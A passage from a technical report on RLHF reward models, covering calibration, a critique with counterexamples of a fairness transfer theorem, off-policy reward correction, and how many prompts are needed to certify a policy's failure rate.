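For the ideal optimized policy at a known β, w is exp(v/β)/Z(x). Among responses scored v, w varies only through 1/Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, so calibration weighted by 1/Z(x) would be enough. But correcting the scores changes Z(x), so the developer has to repeat the correction until the scores and Z(x) stop changing. The weighting also has to be recomputed for each β.

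Developers could also recalibrate for the new policy by reweighting labelled responses by the density ratio w. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that this gives approximate calibration when the ratio is known, and describes the problem as hopeless when the ratio is unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved. With language models, the ratio is known for any given response, because developers can compute the response's probability under both policies. But reweighting can add a lot of variance. When the ratio averages 793 over the new policy's responses, as in the earlier example of a rare bad response at β = 1, 1,000 reweighted labels carry about as much information as one or two labels on responses sampled from the new policy.

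*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines decision calibration for a class of loss functions that the forecaster specifies. Anyone whose loss is in that class can act as if the predictions were correct. They will incur the loss they expected, and they couldn't have done better by following the decision rule for another loss in the class. In *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues achieve a similar guarantee by making predictions unbiased, for each action, over the occasions when a decision maker would choose it. Their method can cover many decision makers at once, but it learns from the outcome after every round, which a frozen reward model can't do.

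For a reward model, the decision maker is the optimizer and its action is the response it returns. The scores need to be unbiased on the responses selected by a given optimizer, such as best-of-16 or KL-regularized training at β = 0.1. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) bounds the loss from approximate decision calibration by 2L|A|ε, where ε is the calibration error, |A| is the number of actions and L is a constant that depends on the payoffs. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.032 for a choice among 16 candidates, but it is too large to be useful for a policy that chooses among 10^51 possible responses. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the no-regret guarantee to a smoothed decision rule, which is closer to what a KL penalty produces than a rule that always chooses the action that looks best.

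Gopalan and colleagues measure miscalibration by the most a decision maker could gain from adjusting the predictions before acting on them. A finite sample can bound this gain if the adjustments never reverse the order of two predictions, but not if every adjustment is allowed. A developer could therefore test whether rescaling the scores could still help. This test wouldn't detect the problem with the two prompts, where the pooled scores are already perfectly calibrated and the correction has to depend on the prompt.

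## Fairness constraints: a claimed transfer theorem and where it needs more assumptions

A fairness constraint on a reward model limits how much some average of its outputs may differ between groups of people. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) claim to prove in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* that a policy trained on a reward model with such a constraint is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward model, apart from a small slack. But the proof has a gap, and small counterexamples show that the theorem is false as stated.

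### What the constraints equalize

Choi and colleagues label every comparison with a sensitive attribute S, such as gender, which should not affect the scores, and an unrestricted attribute U, such as age, which may. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice, σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)). Their method, FARO, can enforce any of three constraints on p.

Demographic parity requires the average of p to differ by at most γ between any two groups. Equalized odds requires the averages to match separately among the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and among those it ranks wrongly. Conditional parity requires the averages to match at each value of U, for example between women and men of the same age. (The paper's name for this is "counterfactual fairness", which usually means something else, namely that an output would stay the same if one person's group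 changed and everything else did not.)

All three constraints concern agreement with annotators. If p averages 0.80 on men's comparisons and 0.70 on women's, the demographic parity violation is 0.10, but we can't tell from this figure what answers the policy will give either group.

To define fairness for a policy, a developer must pick an outcome, such as refusing a request or recommending a loan. The policy is fair if the rate of that outcome, averaged over a group's prompts, is about the same for every group. The disparity is the largest difference between any two groups' rates.

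### FARO's training method and certificate

FARO adds the constraints to the Bradley-Terry loss, each with its own penalty. In every round, it trains the reward model with the penalties fixed, then raises the penalty on any constraint the model still violates, up to a cap R. After T rounds, it averages the weights from all rounds. To limit the number of constraints, it compares each group with one reference group, so two other groups can differ by up to the sum of their tolerances.

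The certificate states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the violation exceeds the tolerance by at most

ρ + R/√T + √(log(1/δ)/n_min),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ρ is the error from stopping each round's training early, R/√T is the error from running only T rounds, and the last term is the sampling error for the smallest group, which supplied n_min comparisons. At δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.10 for a group with 300 comparisons and 0.01 for one with 30,000. With R = 1, reducing the middle term to 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds, and the published algorithm starts each round from random weights.

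The proof also assumes convexity to show that the averaged weights satisfy the constraints if the separate rounds satisfy them on average. Each constraint bounds a difference between two groups from above and below, so this step works only if that difference is linear in the weights. Even with a linear reward layer, it isn't, because σ is nonlinear. Averaging the weights of neural networks that started from different random weights may produce a network that behaves like none of them. A developer would do better to measure the violation on held-out comparisons, which is easy. The rest of this section assumes that the bound on the reward model holds.

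### The transfer theorem

Research on fairness in other systems gives some reason for caution. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) studied decisions made in stages, such as choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire, and showed that the whole process can be unfair even if each stage is fair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proved similar results for combinations of classifiers. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) found that even two fair stages can produce an arbitrarily unfair result when the second depends on who passed the first, as when a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Best-of-N is similar in that it samples a set of responses and then picks the one the reward model scores highest.

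Theorem 5.4 of Choi and colleagues compares two reward models trained on the same data, one with a FARO constraint and one without. A developer optimizes a policy against each, starting from the same reference policy and using the same β. The theorem asserts that

Δ(π_fair) ≤ Δ(π_plain) + ε,

where Δ is the policy's fairness violation and ε is the slack from the reward model's certificate.

The proof starts from the formula for the ideal optimized policy, so at best it covers that policy and not the output of PPO. The next step is that a larger reward gap leads to a larger gap in probability, which is correct for the log-odds between two responses to the same prompt. The proof then moves from this to the claim that the disparity between groups must rise and fall with the reward model's violation. If that claim held, the theorem would follow, because the constrained reward model's violation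 is at most ε, while the other model's can be any size.

The inference about groups is wrong because the reward model's fairness violation is an average over the pairs that annotators compared, whereas the policy's disparity depends on the score of every response, the reference policy and β. Two reward models with the same violation can therefore produce very different policies.

### A fair reward model with an unfair policy

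In a constructed example, two groups each have one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and a refusal C. The reference policy gives A and B probability 0.49 each and C probability 0.02. Annotators compared only A and B, and always preferred A. Let β = 1.

The constrained reward model scores A exactly 1 above B in both groups. The average of p is 0.731 in each, so the violation is zero. The unconstrained model has a gap of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, which gives averages of 0.731 and 0.881 and a violation of 0.15. The table shows the ideal optimized policy for each:

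| Reward model | Group | Scores of A, B, C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 72.3% | 26.6% | 1.1% |
| Constrained | 2 | 1, 0, 5 | 27.8% | 10.2% | 62.0% |
| Unconstrained | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 72.3% | 26.6% | 1.1% |
| Unconstrained | 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

With the "fair" reward model, the policy refuses 1% of the time in one group and 62% in the other. With the "unfair" one, the refusal rates differ by less than one percentage point. The theorem still fails if disparity is measured as the largest gap for any of the three responses, which is 61 percentage points with the "fair" model and 15 with the "unfair" one.

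No comparison involves C, so neither the loss nor the constraint restricts its score, and the certificate can't rule out a score of 5. Nothing suggests, though, that FARO makes such a score more likely than ordinary training does.

Comparing C as well would help only a little. Suppose annotators judge pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, and always prefer A to C and C to B. Only 7.5% of the pairs include C. On those pairs, the constrained model's p averages 0.616 in the first group and 0.506 in the second, so the violation over all pairs is 0.008. A developer with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept this reward model. As with average error bounds, optimization then makes C far more common than it was in the data used to certify the reward model.

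### Two responses are enough to break monotonicity

The theorem's reasoning does work in one simple case. If there are only A and B, the reference policy gives each half the time and β = 1, the policy gives A with exactly the probability that the reward model gives to A winning. The policy's disparity then equals the reward model's violation. At other values of β, the order can reverse:

| Reward gap in the two groups | Reward model's violation | Policy's disparity at β = 1 | Policy's disparity at β = 0.1 |
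|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.4 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.482 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.000000002 |

At β = 0.1, the reward model with the slightly smaller violation produces a disparity of 48 percentage points while the other produces almost none, so a slack of 0.1 is too small to cover the difference.

Best-of-N is even more sensitive because it uses only the ranking. If A scores 0.01 above B in one group and 0.01 below it in the other, the violation is only 0.005, but best-of-8 returns A 99.6% of the time in the first group and 0.4% of the time in the second.

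Fairness does transfer if Δ is computed from the policy's implicit rewards, β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), as Choi and colleagues do for DPO. For the ideal optimized policy, differences between these implicit rewards equal differences between the reward model's scores, so the policy has the same violation as the reward model at every β. But this version of Δ doesn't measure what users receive. In the example with refusals, it is zero for the policy that refuses one group 62% of the time.

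An earlier version, *Fairness-Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues), states the same theorem "under standard monotonicity assumptions". The 2026 version drops that phrase, although the proof needs the assumptions. The theorem may be true with them, but they already contain most of its conclusion.

### Equal averages and unequal spread

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, define a reward model as fair if it gives equally good answers the same average score in every group. They tested eight reward models on 2,000 scientific abstracts from each of eight disciplines, treating the disciplines as occupational groups. For every reward model, average scores showed statistically significant differences in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines.

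Such differences might not affect a policy, because the abstracts are responses to different prompts. Adding a constant to every score for the economists' prompts would change their average score but not the policy's answers. Song and colleagues suggest that the unfairness could reach the policy, but they didn't train one to test this.

Equal averages are no guarantee of fairness either, because optimization also responds to the spread of the scores. Suppose the reference policy's responses to a prompt have normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation s. The ideal optimized policy multiplies the density exp(−(v − μ)²/(2s²)) by exp(v/β). Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of

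μ + s²/β.

Take two groups with μ = 0, one with s = 1 and the other with s = 1.5:

| Policy | Average score, s = 1 | Average score, s = 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| β = 1 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.50 | 2.50 |

At β = 1, the share of responses scoring above 2 rises from 2% to 16% in the first group and from 9% to 57% in the second. The second group gets much better answers if the scores are accurate, but if the wider spread in its scores is just noise, its policy has moved further from the reference for no benefit.

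FARO's demographic parity often detects a difference in spread, because wider gaps usually raise p. But it can miss the difference when the reward model sometimes scores the response the annotator rejected higher. For example, the average p is 0.731 when the gap is 1 and always favours the annotator's choice, and also when the gap is 3 and favours that choice 75.5% of the time. At β = 1, with a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second.

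### The drift bound

Choi and colleagues also bound how much less fair a policy can become during optimization:

Δ(π) ≤ Δ(π_ref) + √(2·KL(π‖π_ref)).

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the change in any event's probability by √(KL/2). If the two groups' rates each move by that amount in opposite directions, the disparity can grow by 2·√(KL/2) = √(2·KL).

Two rates can never differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no information once it reaches 1, which happens at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). When no two responses tie, best-of-N has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.19 for N = 2 and 0.64 for N = 4. The bound therefore allows a disparity to grow by 62 percentage points under best-of-2 and gives no information for best-of-4.

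The bound also uses the wrong KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in a group's rate by the divergence on that group's own prompts, but the objective J uses the average over all prompts. Suppose one group supplies 10% of the prompts, and the reference policy gives A half the time in both groups. Optimization raises this rate to 95% in the small group and leaves the other unchanged. The divergence is 0.495 within the small group but only 0.049 on average. The stated bound on the disparity is then 0.31, but the actual disparity is 0.45. The optimized policy in this example maximizes J at β = 1 when the reward gap is 2.94 in the small group and 0 in the large one, so the proposition fails for a policy it is meant to cover.

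The correct bound on the added disparity between groups 1 and 2 is

√(KL₁/2) + √(KL₂/2),

where KL₁ and KL₂ are the divergences within each group. In the example, this gives 0.497. A developer who wants to use it has to log the KL divergence separately for each group. Even then, it limits how far a policy can drift without using the reward model's fairness at all. An unconstrained reward model gets the same guarantee.

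### Assumptions that restore transfer

The most direct repair is to require that every response score the same under matched prompts, apart from a constant added to all the scores for one prompt. Matched prompts x and x′ differ only in the group they mention, such as "a female patient" and "a male patient". Suppose the reference policy also gives the same response probabilities for both. The constant cancels in the formula for the ideal optimized policy, so that policy gives the same response probabilities for x and x′ at every β. So does best-of-N sampling. If both groups ask the same mix of matched questions, every outcome occurs at the same rate in both groups.

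When the scores match only to within d, the log-odds bound from the section on robustness applies. Two probabilities whose log-odds differ by at most 2d/β differ by at most tanh(d/(2β)). For d = 0.1, this limit is 5 percentage points at β = 1 and 46 at β = 0.1.

The reference policy also has to match across groups, because any differences in it carry over to the trained policy, as they do for reworded prompts. Suppose the reference policy gives a favourable answer 50% of the time in one group and 30% in the other. If the reward model scores favourable answers 1 higher than unfavourable ones in both groups, training at β = 1 raises these rates to 73% and 54%. The disparity only falls from 20 to 19 percentage points, even though the reward model treats the groups identically.

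Groups often ask different questions, as Song and colleagues point out, and then there may be no matched prompts. For a single prompt, the ideal optimized policy produces an outcome O with probability

P(O|x) = E_ref[1_O·exp(r̂(x,y)/β)] / E_ref[exp(r̂(x,y)/β)],

where 1_O is 1 for responses with that outcome and 0 for others. The rates are therefore equal at every β if scores and outcomes have the same joint distribution under the reference policy in both groups, prompt for prompt. That is a far stronger requirement than FARO's, which equalizes one average over recorded pairs.

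Matched prompts shouldn't always have the same score. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled 1,737 pairs as needing the same answer and 379 as needing different ones, for example because the attribute changes a health risk. For the remaining 466, either was reasonable. Someone has to make these judgements before any constraint on matched prompts makes sense.

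### FARO's experiments

Choi and colleagues trained reward models from three small language models on PRISM, a set of comparisons with demographic information about the annotators. They tested the reward models on BBQ and HolisticBias. BBQ is a multiple-choice benchmark in which some questions lack the information needed to answer, so choosing a person over "can't be determined" can reveal a stereotype. The option the reward model scored highest counted as its answer. HolisticBias is a set of prompts about people with many different identities. For each prompt, the reward model picked one of ten sampled responses, and a separate classifier rated the toxicity of that response. The toxicity ratio is the average toxicity of the picked responses divided by the average for ordinary samples.

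| Language model and measure | Baseline | FARO, demographic parity | FARO, equalized odds | FARO, conditional parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BBQ bias | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini, BBQ bias | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, BBQ bias | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity ratio | 0.712 | 0.462 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| Phi-3-Mini, toxicity ratio | 1.007 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
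| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, toxicity ratio | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.935 |

The bias scores are for questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Bias fell in every case, and accuracy on these questions stayed within about 1.3 points of the baseline or improved. The change in toxicity was large for Gemma and small for the other two models.

These experiments don't test the transfer theorem. The BBQ results describe the reward model's own choices, with no policy involved. Picking from ten samples (best-of-10) is a mildly optimized policy, but the experiment measured its average toxicity, not differences between groups. Choi and colleagues also varied β for Gemma and found that values between 0.03 and 0.1 balanced fairness and accuracy well. However, they describe using the reward model only to score answers and rerank samples, and report no reinforcement learning run.

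The BBQ comparison also lacks the theorem's baseline, an unconstrained reward model trained on the same data. It uses the original language model instead, and the scores for Gemma come from earlier published results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on PRISM rather than from the fairness constraint. To test the theorem, a developer would train reward models with and without the constraint on the same data, run the same reinforcement learning against each, and compare the rates of some outcome across groups.

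Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, did train policies, but they define fairness differently. They treat the score gap in each comparison as a resource and train the model to distribute it evenly across comparisons. One of their measures, Jain's index, is (Σa)²/(n·Σa²) for n gaps a. It equals 1 when all gaps are equal and 0.8 for gaps of 1 and 3. When two sentences differed in how stereotypical they were, their reward models scored them more similarly than an ordinary reward model did, with about the same accuracy. Adding the measure to DPO raised Llama 3's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, from 16.7% to between 20.5% and 21.1%. They didn't measure disparities between groups in the trained policies. Equal gaps also wouldn't prevent the failure with refusals, since every gap between compared responses in that case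 is exactly 1.

### Group disparities before and after optimization

Demir and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how reinforcement learning affects disparities. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 prompts that mention no people. The resulting policy responded almost identically to matched prompts but was not very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO, using an ordinary public reward model from the Skywork series and matched prompts that called for the same answer.

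The policy became more helpful and less fair. Of the five training methods compared, plain GRPO ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval, which tests whether yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals change with a person's demographic description. Language-model judges also gave it the lowest scores for keeping substance, tone and assumed ability consistent, and for avoiding needless remarks about race or gender.

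To find out why, Demir and colleagues scored identical responses under both versions of a prompt. Scores averaged 0.243 higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a black one, and 0.236 higher for a man than for a woman. Most of this is harmless to the policy, because a constant shift for a whole prompt cancels. But the size of the shift depended on where the response came from:

| Change to the prompt | Shift for responses written for the white or male version | Shift for responses written for the black or female version | Difference |
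|---|---|---|---|
| Black to white | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.178 |
| Female to male | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.291 |

The differences in the last column don't cancel, and they show that the reward model prefers answers tailored to the group in the prompt, even when the group is irrelevant. For an ideal optimized policy at β = 0.1, a difference of 0.178 changes the odds between the two kinds of answer by a factor of 5.9, and a difference of 0.291 changes them by a factor of 18. This is the same mechanism as in the constructed examples, but in a real reward model.

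They also tried four ways of correcting for bias during policy training. The most successful takes the answers written for each version of a prompt, swaps the demographic words where needed, and scores both sets under the same prompt. It then penalizes any difference between the two average scores. This method got the highest marks from the judges and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. However, bias still grew during training under all four methods, though more slowly.

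Another of the four made the policy's next-token probabilities similar under both prompts. The policy did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended answers, where it inserted demographic phrases into otherwise similar text. This is a reason for caution about FARO's BBQ results, even as evidence of how a reward model affects ordinary conversations.

A developer could instead try to fix the cause of the reward model's sensitivity. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) traces such biases mainly to the preference data, since different base models developed similar biases after training on the same data. Augmenting the data substantially reduced the biases without lowering accuracy, and the improvement extended to demographic phrases absent from training. Augmentation therefore brings a reward model closer to giving matched prompts identical scores,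 the condition under which fairness transfers.

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, use a fairness reward model without training a policy. They sample several chains of reasoning about a decision, such as whether to grant bail, score each for fairness, and give the biased ones less weight in the final decision.

Optimization may also leave existing biases in place. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF with three methods, including DPO and a form of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Using tweets with the same meaning in both dialects, they measured which personality traits the model associated with speakers of African American English and Standard American English before and after training. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of these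 covert associations much, though associations with explicit mentions of race were easier to change. The biases were harder to change after supervised fine-tuning, which reduced the average shift in covert trait associations under DPO from 0.175 to 0.053. These scores are based on the probabilities of single words, not full responses, but they are consistent with the formula for the ideal optimized policy, in which the reference policy's disparities persist unless the rewards change them.

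## Where to place assurance: the reward model, the optimization loop or the finished policy

A constraint like FARO's doesn't determine how the trained policy will treat different groups, so a developer who cares about that must also examine the policy. For this and other properties, a developer can certify the reward model, run checks during optimization or test the finished policy, and money spent on one isn't available for the others.

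### Certifying the reward model once

Several teams can train policies on the same reward model, so they can all rely on one certificate for it. Checking the reward model first also lets a developer find flaws in it before paying for policy training.

Privacy benefits most from placing assurance at the reward model. If the reward model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1, then 20 policies trained on it with public prompts and public reference policies are jointly private at ε = 1, because training them only post-processes the reward model. Training 20 policies directly on the records, each at ε = 1, could bring the total privacy loss up to ε = 20. Tests of the finished policies can't replace this guarantee, because a failed attempt to extract a record is evidence about only one attack, whereas differential privacy limits every attack.

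Score certificates are harder to reuse. Suppose a supplier certifies that a reward model's average error is 0.01 on the responses of one reference policy. A customer who runs best-of-4 from that policy can compute a bound of 0.04, and one who runs best-of-64 gets 0.64. A customer who starts from a different language model can't compute a bound without knowing how much more likely that model is to give each response than the reference policy is. That customer may also want a different reward model, since Razin and colleagues found that the best one to train on depends on the language model.

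### Following the policy as it moves

Bounds on average error fail because the policy ends up far from the responses the developer checked. Frequent checks keep that distance short. Suppose training runs in ten stages, and no response becomes more than twice as common in any one stage. If the developer measures the reward model's average error only at the start, they have to multiply it by up to 1,024 to bound the error on the final policy's responses. Measuring again on fresh responses after every stage keeps that factor to at most 2. But with 300 labelled responses per check, ten checks require 3,000 labels, and training has to wait for them.

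SignCert-PO and pessimistic penalties also act during optimization, but they leave the reward model unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues' off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM) retrains the reward model for the current policy without new labels. It uses importance weighting, which counts each old record more or less heavily so that the old data can substitute for new data.

The comparisons came from pairs of responses that the reference policy wrote. A pair's weight is the chance that the current policy would write both responses, divided by the chance that the reference policy would:

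w = (π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) · (π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The annotator's probability of preferring y_w cancels in the weight w, because people's judgement of a pair doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. If the current policy generates the winning response three times as often as the old policy did and the losing response half as often, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. Averaging w times the Bradley-Terry loss over the old pairs gives, in expectation, the loss on new pairs from the current policy.

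Ackermann and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons N grows, this weighted fit approaches the best that the reward model can do on the current policy's responses. Part of their bound on the remaining gap in loss is

W·C·√(2·ln(2/δ)/N),

where W is the largest weight, C is the largest possible loss on one record, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. A weight multiplies two density ratios, so if responses can become ten times as common, W can be 100. With C = 5, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 comparisons, this part is 4.3, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 5. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 184 million comparisons. The bound also concerns the loss on comparisons, not the policy's shortfall.

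Real weights can be much larger than 100, because small changes in each token's probability multiply. If every token in two 50-token responses becomes 10% more likely, the pair's weight is about 13,800. A few records would dominate the fit. To avoid this, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, and compare the current policy with a mixture of itself and the reference policy instead of the reference policy alone. With these settings, a pair that has become a million times rarer still has a weight of about 0.99, so in practice the method's correction is much weaker than the theorem's.

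In the experiments, they retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and made the latest policy the new anchor for the KL penalty. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives win rates against reference responses:

| Task and policy | Before optimization | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
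| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

OCRM did better in every row, although only the first row's result is an average over several random seeds. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, OCRM's win rate was 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO.

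It is less clear that the corrected reward model caused the gain. In a separate run on Pythia 1B, PPO reached 59.6% and three-stage OCRM reached 71.7%. Moving the KL anchor while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, so the new anchor alone could account for about two thirds of the gain. Ordinary PPO with a weaker KL penalty didn't match OCRM at any strength tested.

The method needs no extra labels, but it requires the probability that the original policy gave to every response in the dataset, so it can't use comparisons collected from unknown models. It still beat PPO with smaller datasets, but DPO did better than both when comparisons were scarce.

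OCRM also weakens data certificates, because each round reuses the same comparisons and the moving KL anchor carries the influence of deleted records into later rounds.

### HC-RLHF: a policy has to pass before anyone gets it

A test of the finished policy directly measures the model that users will talk to, so it doesn't depend on β, on density ratios or on whether PPO converged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) builds such a test into training. Its method, HC-RLHF, returns either a policy that has passed the test or the message "No Solution Found".

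The method starts with two sets of labels, one marking which response is more helpful and the other marking which is more harmful. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harm labels, both with the Bradley-Terry loss. It then splits the prompts into a large set for training the policy and a smaller set held out from training.

The next step searches for a policy with a high average reward, subject to the usual KL penalty and a limit on cost:

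average cost + K·(standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the threshold the developer has chosen. A multiplier on the cost rises while the policy violates the limit and falls once it complies. The term with K is a deliberate safety margin. The search looks at the same training prompts over and over, so it can end up with a policy that only appears to meet the limit. For batches of 64 responses, a test set of 4,000 and a 10% error rate, the paper's formula gives K = 0.69. The final test will require a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations.

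In the safety test, the policy answers each of the m held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. The method then computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

sample mean + t·(sample standard deviation)/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.65 for 95% confidence. If the bound is no higher than τ, the developer gets the policy. Take τ = 0, a sample mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 4. With 400 prompts the bound is +0.03 and the policy fails. With 1,000 prompts and the same mean, the bound is −0.09 and it passes.

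An unsafe policy has a true average cost above τ, so it can pass only if the upper bound falls below the true average. That happens with probability at most δ, the chosen error rate.

A policy that has passed the test is not necessarily safe with probability 1 − δ. If every candidate the search produces is unsafe, every policy that passes is unsafe. In that case, at δ = 0.1, a developer who runs a new search and uses new test prompts after each "No Solution Found" could get an unsafe policy through the test after about ten attempts.

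Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1, and it never returned an unsafe policy. Thirty successes in independent trials would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the claimed 10% limit, but these trials resampled the same data and so weren't independent. Every candidate passed the test, so the experiment didn't show whether the method would reject an unsafe one.

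In another experiment, with 4,000 prompts held out for the test, they lowered the threshold τ from 0 to −12 in steps. Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the safety margin or the test, missed the threshold at −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met every threshold. They ran the experiment once at each threshold.

### The test relies on the learned cost model

The safety test uses a cost model trained on human labels to score every response, and no person judges the responses. The guarantee therefore applies to the policy's average *learned* cost, and it again depends on an intermediate artifact.

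Worse, training has just pushed the policy toward responses that this cost model scores as harmless, which is overoptimization again, with cost in place of reward. Suppose the cost model gives −2 to everything the trained policy writes. This score is correct for 70% of the responses, but the other 30% are harmful in a way the cost model misses and have a true cost of 5. The true average is then 0.3·5 − 0.7·2 = +0.1, above the threshold of 0, yet the policy would pass however many prompts were tested.

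The threshold in HC-RLHF has no fixed meaning, because the loss doesn't tie a cost of 0 to any particular level of harm. As with rewards, adding 5 to every cost would fit the labels equally well, but some policies that now pass would fail. Safe RLHF used extra loss terms that pushed the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

A test of average cost can also miss rare disasters, even when the costs are perfectly accurate. Suppose a policy's responses cost −1, except for one in a thousand that costs 2,000. Its average cost is about +1, so it is unsafe. But a test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such response, in which case the sample standard deviation is 0 and the policy passes. The proof assumes that sample means are normally distributed, which is badly wrong here. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality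 as an alternative that needs only bounded costs. With costs between −1 and 2,000 and 1,000 prompts, it adds a margin of 77 to the sample mean, so no policy could pass.

The independent evidence on harm is weaker than the guarantee suggests. GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts, more harmful on 29 and tied on 25, a difference of borderline statistical significance. HC-RLHF's advantage in helpfulness was clearer, with 55 wins and 30 losses.

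### How many prompts a test needs

People could instead judge the held-out responses, marking each as a failure or not. If the policy's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Seeing none rules out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate for which that chance is below 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, this bounds the failure rate at about 3/n, so certifying a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts, all without a failure.

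The arithmetic changes if the developer picks a winner from several candidates using the same test. A policy that fails on exactly 0.1% of prompts has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 of them. With 20 such policies, and independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall error at 5%, each candidate's test must have an error rate of at most 5%/20, or 1 in 400. Because 400 is 20², the logarithm exactly doubles, and so does the number of prompts:

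| Failure rate to rule out | Prompts for one policy | Prompts when choosing among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,912 |

The number of prompts needed grows slowly after that, and choosing among 1,000 candidates at 0.1% takes about 9,900. A developer can also choose on one set of prompts and test only the winner on a fresh set, which brings the final test back to 2,995 prompts.

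A test that allows no failures will often reject good policies. A policy that fails once in 5,000 prompts has a failure rate a fifth of the 0.1% limit, but a 3,000-prompt test would reject it 45% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the number of prompts needed to about 4,740.

The prompts also have to be independent. If 3,000 prompts come from 300 templates, and a policy that fails on one version of a template usually fails on all of them, the test provides little more evidence than 300 independent prompts would.

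Judges also miss some failures. If they recognize only 80% of them, zero recorded failures in 3,000 prompts bounds the true failure rate at 0.125% instead of 0.1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,750 prompts. That correction works only if the 80% holds for the trained policy's own failures. A policy trained to score well with a learned judge may fail mostly in ways that judge misses, which is a good reason to use a different judge for the test.

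### When real use is not like the test

Even with perfect judges, the bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues state this assumption and note that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. Suppose a policy always fails on a certain trick phrase, which appears in one prompt out of 10,000. It passes a test of 3,000 prompts 74% of the time, which is the correct result because its failure rate is well under 0.1%. If the phrase spreads to 5% of prompts, the failure rate rises to 5%.

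A developer can partly allow for differences between the prompts in the test and those in use. If no prompt is more than D times as common in use as in the test distribution, the failure rate in use is at most D times the certified rate. No finite D covers prompts that occur in use but never in the test distribution.

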